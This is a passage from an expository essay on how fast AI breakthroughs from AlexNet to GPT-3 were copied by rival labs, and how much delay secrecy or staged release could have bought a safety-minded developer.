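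A year later many of the doubters had switched to convolutional networks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history, lists every team's score, so readers can compare the same laboratories' results from one year to the next. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent after it added a convolutional network, and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3. The Tokyo group, the runner-up in 2012, stayed with hand-designed features and improved only from 26.2 to 24.4.

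Unlike Cireşan's victories, the contest made the result very hard to dismiss and gave imitators a way to check their work. Every team had the same 1.2 million pictures to train on and the organisers kept the test labels to themselves, so nobody could attribute the ten-point margin to an easy test. The Berkeley copy had an error rate of 19.2 per cent, against 18.2 for a single network of the original design, and the team attributed the difference to skipping one step, altering the colours of the training pictures. Without a shared test, a laboratory whose copy falls short can't easily tell whether it has made a mistake or the original claim was inflated. *Academic competitions* (2023), a review of such contests, calls this one a catalyst and a test bed for the new methods, though not their source.

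Copying AlexNet still took skill. In 2013, seven of the sixteen convolutional teams did worse than AlexNet even though they had the paper and could use the public code, and three of those seven also did worse than Tokyo's entry, which used older methods. But a lead ends as soon as one imitator catches up, so these weaker results did not prolong AlexNet's.

The years when convolutional networks were neglected would not have helped a safety-minded inventor much. The idea was in print the whole time, so nobody had a lead, and hardly anyone had reason to study the dangers of a method that most of the field thought would never work. Early inventors of the magnetron, in several countries, also did not pursue it. AlexNet's makers gained a lead only once their network worked, and they lost most of it within months of the contest.

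### What the inventors could have kept back

Hardware did not stop other teams from copying AlexNet. Two graphics cards cost about $1,000, and by 2013 several teams were training networks on a single card in two to ten days. The training images were public, and so were convolutional layers, gradient descent and ReLUs. Hinton's group had described dropout in a separate paper in 2012. The group could have kept secret only Krizhevsky's fast code, the settings he had found in a year of trial and error, and the fact that the combination worked.

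The ImageNet contest would have let the AlexNet team announce its score while withholding its code and settings. In 2013 the Amsterdam team left out identifying details of its new method for locating objects, because a paper on it was still under review, and still won that event. Similar secrecy about AlexNet would have hurt some imitators. A team from Singapore thanked Alex Krizhevsky for sharing his core code, and one from a Chinese police research institute built directly on the public version. The strongest rivals needed the code less. Google used its own software, and a group of Microsoft researchers and Chinese students wrote a training system that ran 30 to 40 per cent faster than Krizhevsky's on a single graphics card. Withholding the code would probably have delayed rivals in matching AlexNet by some months, but would hardly have delayed Google's first copy.

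Hiding the result altogether would have delayed rivals longer. A rival would have had to believe, as Sutskever did in 2011 without proof, that a larger image dataset would make neural networks much better. Krizhevsky needed about a year once he started. Cireşan's group already had a convolutional network running on graphics cards, and LeCun's group at New York University had experience with such networks and believed in them. If either group had turned to ImageNet in late 2012, it might have matched AlexNet by the end of 2013. A delay of one to two years is a reasonable guess, though it depends on when somebody else would have made the attempt.

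Hinton and his students would also have lost out by keeping their results secret. Baidu made its offer because they had shown in public that their network worked, and a rival that published first would have taken the credit. Joliot's team in Paris faced the same risk of being beaten to publication in 1939, with much more at stake, and chose to publish.

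## 2013–2019: Deep reinforcement learning for games

In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. The program ran its convolutions on the fast code that Krizhevsky had published with AlexNet. DeepMind's method, deep reinforcement learning, spread to many other laboratories within a few years but led to very few products in that time.

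### How the Atari program learned

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned to play Atari games this way. The state was the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. The actions were the game's 4 to 18 possible moves. The reward was 1 when the score rose, −1 when it fell and 0 otherwise.

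An action may pay off only thousands of steps later, so the program needs more than the immediate reward. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. A convolutional network takes in the state and outputs one such value for each action, which is why DeepMind named it a deep Q-network, or DQN. Nobody can tell the network the correct values, so it learns from a target that it computes partly from its own estimates:

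target = *r* + *γ* × (highest *Q* available in the next state)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Gradient descent moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a little towards the target. When the network learns that a state leads to a point, the state before it gets a higher target. Over many games, the higher values spread back to the moves that set up the point.

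Training on the screens in the order they appear tends to fail, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. If the program mostly moves left, most of its training screens show the left side of the game, and it learns little about the right. DQN therefore keeps the latest million frames in a replay memory and trains on random batches of 32. It also picks every move at random at first, and later one move in ten, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

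DeepMind's DQN used the same network design for seven games and trained on 10 million frames of each. That is at least 46 hours of continuous play per game, whereas the human expert had about two hours. DQN beat the expert at three games, including Breakout, where it averaged 168 points to the expert's 31. At Seaquest, which rewards longer plans, it scored 1,705 to the expert's 28,010.

As with convolutional networks, the basic idea had been around for years. About two decades earlier, a program had taught itself to play backgammon at a superhuman level. Early attempts to repeat this in chess and Go did less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case.

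Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, weeks after the Atari paper. As with AlexNet, Google gained the inventors but not exclusive use of the method, because the paper listed the size of every layer and most of the training settings. In February 2015 DeepMind published a stronger version of the method, called DQN, in *Nature* and released the code. DQN reached human level at many of 49 games, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). OpenAI made experiments easier by releasing Gym, a free set of standard tasks, in April 2016, and Baselines, free versions of the main algorithms, in May 2017. By then outsiders were already extending DQN. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) improved its play in two of the hardest Atari games by starting its practice from points that human players had reached.

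### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn, and the board has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). No computer can check that many positions. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like good amateurs.

AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, combined two networks with a search. The policy network suggested moves. It learned from 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. The value network looked at a position and estimated who would win. The search used both to explore possible continuations, going down one branch at a time. David Wu, who later built a Go program called KataGo, gives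 a typical rule for choosing the branch in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). At each position, the search takes the move with the highest

*V* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*V* is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move, and *P* is the probability the policy network gives it. *N* is the number of times the search has already visited any of the moves available here, *n* is the number of times it has visited this one, and *c* is a constant. A move scores well if it has led to good positions so far, or if the policy network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely visited it.

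In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player and the European champion. DeepMind didn't announce the result until late January 2016, so its lead stayed hidden for more than three months. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero, announced on 18 October 2017, was simpler and stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. According to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind removed the human games, the hand-designed descriptions of the board and the quick random games that earlier programs played out to guess the winner, and merged the separate policy and value networks into one. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played itself. Because the search looks ahead, it chooses better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the game's winner. The improved network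 then made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it had played itself about five million times by then. That December, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. The new program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

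### How long the copies took

On 28 January 2016, just as news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui came out, a vice-president of the Chinese company Tencent asked an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, whether he was confident about building a Go program. Liu knew little about the subject and said he would have to do some research. According to Synced (2017), the program, later named Fine Art, played like an intermediate amateur in its first demonstration on 4 March and was stronger than most advanced amateurs by the end of June. It first beat a professional on 23 August, ten months after AlphaGo had. On 28 November it won five of six online games against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player.

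Park was a much stronger player than Fan, so Fine Art had probably matched the original AlphaGo after about 13 months. Online games are often quick, which favours machines, so it may have reached that level in slow games a little later. In March 2017 Fine Art won all 11 of its games at a computer Go tournament in Tokyo. Its 13-person team had largely followed the design in DeepMind's paper. AlphaGo did not take part, but it had kept improving. That January it had won 60 games in a row against leading professionals, Quartz reported.

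These dates don't fit LeCun's recollection that others reproduced AlphaGo "within three months". Three months after the announcement, Fine Art still played at amateur level. LeCun may have been thinking of his own company's copy of AlphaGo Zero. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, say that Facebook's team started early that year, and that by 2 May its program had beaten four leading professionals 14–0 and the team had published both code and weights. The work took three or four months, but the release came more than six months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Facebook also had a head start from its earlier Go program, Darkforest, which was runner-up at the Tokyo tournament in 2016.

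Even this experienced team found AlphaGo Zero hard to copy. DeepMind had released neither its code nor its weights, and the papers left out several settings, including the constant *c* in the search rule. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that they could not reproduce their own first model because they had changed the code while it was training, so they had to train another from scratch, which took 20 million games.

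Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, had no such computing power. A week after DeepMind's announcement, he released the code for Leela Zero, another copy, and relied on hundreds of volunteers to generate games on their own machines. Facebook's program beat Leela Zero 198–2 the following spring, but the volunteers kept generating games, and Leela Zero eventually overtook Facebook's program.

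Wu's KataGo became stronger than Facebook's final model with about a fiftieth of the computing. Wu had the program search deeply on only a quarter of the moves, so that it finished more games in the same time. He also had the network predict the score and who would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. If a player loses because of a misjudgement in one corner, the network can then learn which corner it was. In two-day trials, training was about 1.4 times slower without the first change and about 1.65 times slower without the ownership and score predictions.

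| Program | Developer | Milestone | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | DeepMind | Beat a professional, October 2015 | 176 graphics cards to play |
| Fine Art | Tencent | Beat a professional, August 2016 | Undisclosed, but less than DeepMind had published |
| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | Code released, October 2017 | Hundreds of volunteers' computers, over years |
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | Announced, December 2017 | 5,000 Google AI chips for several days |
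| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | Weights released, May 2018 | 2,000 graphics cards for about two weeks |
| KataGo | Wu | First released, February 2019 | About 27 graphics cards for 19 days |

By early 2019, Tian and colleagues listed four other open copies of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero and at least five private programs. One of the open copies, PhoenixGo, came from Tencent, which also gave away a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind did not try to stop these projects. The American Go Association reported that DeepMind had no plans to release AlphaGo widely, but that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was happy for others to use the research.

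### Why so few products followed

These programs learned from an enormous number of attempts. A person playing five games of Go a day would need about 11,000 years to play the 20 million games behind Facebook's model. A computer can play that many because Go's exact rules and clear winner let it simulate the game perfectly, with very little computation per move. An Atari emulator has the same advantages. A robot in a warehouse or a program that treats patients has no such simulator, and its mistakes during practice would be expensive or dangerous.

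In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis could therefore only hope that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use or new materials. Liu spoke of self-driving cars and health care as distant prospects, and for the near future had in mind Tencent's Go website, where Fine Art was already playing. Laboratories mostly moved on to harder games. By August 2019, Tencent, OpenAI and DeepMind all had programs for complex video games, according to Synced (2019).

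The results were also hard to reproduce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested four popular algorithms on simulated robots that learn to move. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five, the averages differed so much that a researcher using a standard statistical test would have concluded that the groups came from two different methods.

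Small choices by programmers mattered as much as luck. Three public versions of the same algorithm, with networks of the same size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same running task. Another algorithm's score on a hopping task fell from 2,790 to 61 when the team gave it a larger network and changed nothing else. Gym gave everyone a shared test, as ImageNet had, but a poor score in reinforcement learning might be the result of a mistake or an unlucky run.

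Henderson and colleagues studied robot control, not Go, and the copies of the Go program did eventually work. A company can also repeat an unlucky training run and keep the best result. So poor reproducibility probably slowed copying and put off some product teams, but the lack of good simulators seems the bigger obstacle. Unreliable behavior was also a problem. Facebook's program won every game against professionals but never fully mastered ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early. Such a weakness loses a game of Go at worst, but a car maker could not accept a similar one in a car.

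The first copy of AlexNet and the first mass product based on it came about two months apart. In Go, Tencent had a working copy within ten months, but four years after AlphaGo's first professional win the method still had no mass product outside games. By then about ten other programs used DeepMind's methods, so the delay gave DeepMind little control. Such a delay would protect people from a system that is dangerous only in wide use, but not from one that is already dangerous in a rival's laboratory.

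The inventor of a new paradigm cannot expect the same delay either. Reinforcement learning later became central to training language models, which already had a mass market. If LeCun's proposed world model worked well, it would also supply the simulator that reinforcement learning lacked.

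## 2017–2021: The transformer, from translation to almost every field

The transformer eventually reached almost every kind of AI product, whereas deep reinforcement learning had reached many laboratories but few products. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built the transformer to translate sentences. In June 2017, they described it in *Attention Is All You Need* and published the code they had used to train and test it. Anyone could copy the design from the first day, but researchers took another three to four years to apply it in most other fields.

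### How attention works

Most of the best translation programs before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer has no running summary. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and updates each list by mixing in information from the other words. This operation is self-attention. For every word, the network computes a query (roughly, what information would help with this word), a key (what information the word has to offer) and a value (the information itself). It then combines them:

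Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the words' queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. *QK*<sup>T</sup> gives a score for every pair of words by multiplying the corresponding entries of one word's query and the other's key and adding up the results. The score is high where the query matches the key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

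In the three words "river bank floods", "bank" could mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. In this example, the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1), so *d* is 4 and √*d* is 2. The two entries in each value stand for water and money.

| Word | Key | Score with the query of "bank" | Score divided by 2 | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
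| bank | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
| floods | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (8, 0) |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives about (8.6, 1.2). "Bank" started evenly split between water and money, and now it is mostly about water. In a real transformer, few of these numbers have such a clear meaning. The smaller 2017 model ran eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel in each layer. It also added a signal for each word's position, because attention alone ignores word order.

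A recurrent network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. In training, a transformer processes all the words together, and the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the text is. It also does less work than a recurrent network on short texts. For *n* words, each represented by *m* numbers, a self-attention layer needs roughly *n*² × *m* operations, and a recurrent layer needs *n* × *m*². For a 50-word sentence with 512 numbers per word, self-attention takes about a tenth as many operations.

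The larger of Google's two models scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, over two points better than any earlier system. The score, called BLEU, measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. The larger model trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and the smaller one trained on the same machine in 12 hours. The smaller model also beat every earlier system on that test, with about a twenty-third of the compute used to train the previous best.

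### From translation to proteins

Within a year, OpenAI had built a language model on Google's transformer. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, June 2018) introduced GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books. After some fine-tuning for each task, it set records on 9 of 12 language tests. Google followed in October with BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported a score of 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, beating GPT's record of 72.8.

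Google released BERT for free too, and a year later built it into its search engine. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How* (Abril, 2019) reports that the company announced the change on 25 October 2019. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* says BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In one of its examples, a Brazilian asked about a visa for a trip to the USA, and the old system missed the importance of the word "to" and returned results for Americans going to Brazil.

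The transformer took longer to spread to images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) wrote in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that it was standard in language but still of limited use in vision. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats them like words. After training on a large collection of pictures, it matched the best convolutional networks and took much less computing to train. Weeks later DeepMind, then Google's sister company, presented AlphaFold 2, which uses attention to predict the shapes of proteins.

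| Step | Developer | Date | Months after the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | 12 |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 16 |
| BERT in Google Search | Google | October 2019 | 28 |
| Vision Transformer | Google | October 2020 | 40 |
| AlphaFold 2 presented | DeepMind | December 2020 | 42 |

Copying the transformer was easy throughout this period, so something else must have delayed its spread to other fields. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they planned to try it on images, audio and video, but someone had to find a good way to turn each kind of data into a sequence, collect enough of it and pay for larger training runs. Google did much of this work but could not keep the benefit to itself, since OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT on the same architecture.

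A safety-minded inventor could have done little with these years. Google's larger 2017 model had 213 million weights and translated sentences, which gave a safety researcher nothing to worry about. By the time transformers had worrying abilities, many developers had them. If the next paradigm also starts out weak and narrow, its inventor could spend the whole lead working on a system that does not yet show the problems that matter.

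### GPT-2's staged release

In 2019 OpenAI tried to slow the spread of a language model to allow more time to prepare for its effects. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that it was withholding the weights, the training code and the data because people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a paper and a much smaller model instead. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but expected that fewer would do so at first and that everyone else would have more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

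In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while it studied the effects of the smaller ones.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released by OpenAI | Share of full size | What other developers had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A Seattle team announced Grover, a similar model, and kept back its largest versions |
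| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had copied GPT-2, and one copy became public |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Larger models were already public |

OpenAI used the nine months for research with four outside institutions, which began after extensive negotiations over legal terms. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, after further training on their texts. Other partners studied bias and ways to detect machine-written text. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, but in November its own detector caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's texts.

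OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found some discussion of misuse but no sign that the people discussing it had the skill to carry it out. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning about GPT-2 had itself drawn some interest in misusing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

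Meanwhile, students were copying GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release a full-size copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, OpenAI called coordination "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Late that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published their copy.

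*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues copied GPT-2. The Grover team's code saved them much of the work, although that team had been cautious with its own largest models. The students changed what the code trained the model to do and left most of the settings alone. GPT-2 had learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, so the students collected a similar set. They wrote to OpenAI several times to check details but got no useful answer. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 did.

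The students argued that withholding GPT-2 was the greater risk, because such models were the best tools for recognising fake text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model in November. OpenAI's detector was built on RoBERTa, which Facebook had derived from Google's BERT. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the web pages that Gokaslan and Cohen had collected also went into developing RoBERTa. The detector therefore drew on the work of four groups with different views on secrecy.

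OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also concluded that it could not rely on secrecy after describing the method and releasing smaller versions, because determined people could build the rest. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable" to find out how far other groups had got with their copies, and they recommended better channels for laboratories to discuss unpublished work. OpenAI still thought staged release was worth repeating.

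OpenAI's restraint delayed a public model of this quality by about six months, and the company lost little by waiting because it had no product to hold back. The delay was long enough to measure several problems but not to solve any of them. It probably prevented little harm, since more than two months passed between the students' release and OpenAI's final report without any visible misuse. GPT-2 was too weak to test whether a delay protects anyone. The episode is better evidence of how copying can defeat restraint, since Leahy's decision to hold back his copy made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs. Joliot's team could likewise defeat Szilard's pact on its own in 1939. Copying has also become far cheaper. By May 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

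### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

OpenAI had at least published a paper on GPT-2, but David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had little more than a short talk to work from when it set out to copy AlphaFold 2.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round, which ran from May to July. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 overall in the contest,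 and Baker's team came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

DeepMind described the system briefly at the contest's conference on 1 December, and promised a paper and software but gave few other details. "I felt like I lost my job at the time," Minkyung Baek, a chemist on Baker's team, recalls in Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. But the talk also gave her ideas to try.

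Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they had learned from it:

- AlphaFold 2 starts from the raw sequences of related proteins, where older programs used statistics computed from them.
- It uses attention in place of convolutions, so it can relate parts of the chain that lie far apart.
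- It passes information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids.
- A transformer then adjusts the positions of the atoms directly.
- Training adjusts the whole system at once, from the input sequence to the final shape.

The team tried many ways of combining these ideas. A two-track version clearly beat the group's earlier program. The researchers then added a third track for positions in space, so that the network could revise distances and positions together. This version, RoseTTAFold, was the best they tested. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and Baek and colleagues suggest that limited graphics-card memory may have been one reason it fell short. Baek gave another possible reason in a *Nature* news story reprinted by Portside: "We don’t have any deep-learning engineers in our lab."

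RoseTTAFold also needed little computing power. DeepMind had reported using several graphics chips for days on a single contest prediction. After searching for related sequences, RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one gaming card to predict the structure of a smaller protein. In June 2021 Baker's team opened a website where anyone could submit a sequence, and by mid-July about 500 people had used it on more than 5,000 proteins. DeepMind released its code on 15 July, the day both groups' papers came out.

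An independent test was already scoring RoseTTAFold's predictions on 15 May, so this first copy of DeepMind's system was working within five and a half months of DeepMind's talk. DeepMind's system had been working since July 2020 at the latest, so its lead over the copy was at least nine and a half months, and the system was hidden for at least four of them. The usual figure for the copy is seven months, counted from the talk to the two papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses that figure as an example of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one group's success persuades others that they can do the same.

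Baker's group was remarkably quick. Facebook had needed over six months to copy AlphaGo Zero, even with a detailed paper to follow. But Baker's group was also the strongest academic team in its field and already had its own neural network for predicting protein structures, so the same five hints would have helped a newcomer much less.

DeepMind could have let the contest publish its scores and skipped the talk. Baker's team would still have known that the problem could be solved, and attention was an obvious thing to try three years after Google had published it. The other four ideas might have taken some months longer to find. A developer that wants that extra time has to withhold its method as well as its code.

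## Since 2020: The cost of computing as a brake on copying

Two master's students copied GPT-2 within about six months, but people like them could not copy GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's architecture and training settings, so rivals knew what to build. They still needed millions of dollars' worth of computing, and engineers who could keep such a large training run going.

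### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, spent about 500 hours in 2022 tracing how models like GPT-3 spread. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, contains case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate copy, OPT-175B from Facebook's parent company Meta, took 23 months. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

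Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, which makes its lead over DeepMind at least 11 months rather than seven. DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3 when it trained Gopher, but it didn't disclose the model for another year, so publication dates alone would put it 19 months behind OpenAI.

Models with open weights took even longer to appear. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved, though Cottier thinks hundreds or thousands of people could qualify. By July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a similar model that an open collaboration had trained with about €3 million from French research agencies. But in November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

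Cottier also estimated what the original and Meta's copy had cost. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
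| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient. Computing still cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind, though Cottier's interval for that ratio runs from 3 to 81.

Cottier ranks access to computing as the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3 and expertise as the second biggest, though more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied the model with about $2 million for computing, because they waste little and own their chips. A team of about four could have done it with about $10 million if its members had a combined two years of full-time experience training language models with at least a billion weights.

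Connor Leahy, the Munich student who had decided against releasing a copy of GPT-2, later helped found EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to copy GPT-3. A cloud company gave the group free computing. By early 2022 EleutherAI had used about a third of GPT-3's training compute to train a model with 20 billion weights, but the model performed worse than GPT-3. Cottier found no equivalent of GPT-3 that academics, volunteers or a very small company had built on their own.

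DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, so money did not hold them back. Yet Google took roughly 18 months to overtake GPT-3. Cottier thinks the two companies had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Publicity about GPT-3 therefore did more to speed up copying than anything else Cottier examined, including donated computing and free software for large training runs.

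This also suggests that hiding the result would have delayed DeepMind more than hiding the code. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months, and that publishing all of a model's settings saves a copier about 8 per cent of the computing cost. Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and on the effects of scale, another developer would have needed about six months to make either discovery, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. The six-month estimate rests largely on judgement and a few researchers' recollections, and Cottier warns that many of the study's conclusions have little hard evidence behind them. Even so, it is hard to see how hiding the code could have caused as long a delay.

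### Why the leader stays ahead while others catch up

Training costs fall every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a network to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out how this affects rich and poor developers. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*(*h*(*i*))

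where *i* is the money invested in training, *h* converts money into compute, and *f* converts compute into performance. Cheaper chips improve *h* and better algorithms improve *f*. An improvement in either has an access effect, which is that a given performance costs less, and a performance effect, which is that a given budget buys more.

Suppose a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, and none of them can yet afford to train a system that finds security holes in software. As training gets cheaper, the large company can train one first, then the firm, and eventually the hobbyist. By then the large company can train something much better, so it is still at the frontier, but it no longer has any control over who can find security holes.

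Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leader could use its better models for defence, for instance by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work in every case. Even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a slightly worse model.

The leader can lose its advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending barely improved them and everyone else could catch up. But Pilz and colleagues think the gap between AI developers has recently widened because leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and have stopped publishing many of the improvements that would make training cheaper for everyone.

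### How long a poorer rival has to wait

The access effect gives a simple estimate of the wait. Suppose a leader spends *C* on training a system, and a rival can spend only *C*/*k*. If the cost of training an equally good system falls *g*-fold a year, it will be *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The rival can afford it when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, so

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 2.1 years if computing costs fall threefold a year, or one year if they fall tenfold. The wait grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so a rival with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

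The two numbers must measure the same thing. If *k* compares budgets in dollars, *g* has to include both cheaper chips and better software (algorithms and data), but if *k* compares numbers of chips, *g* should include only software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in chips. If software improves threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. An inspector who watched only the largest computing centres would soon miss most of the places where someone could train the model.

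According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

Estimates of software progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates around tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho's 2024 study found threefold, but it left out post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked specifically at how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute. One way of averaging the results gave the sixtyfold figure in the title, but the overall guess was twentyfold.

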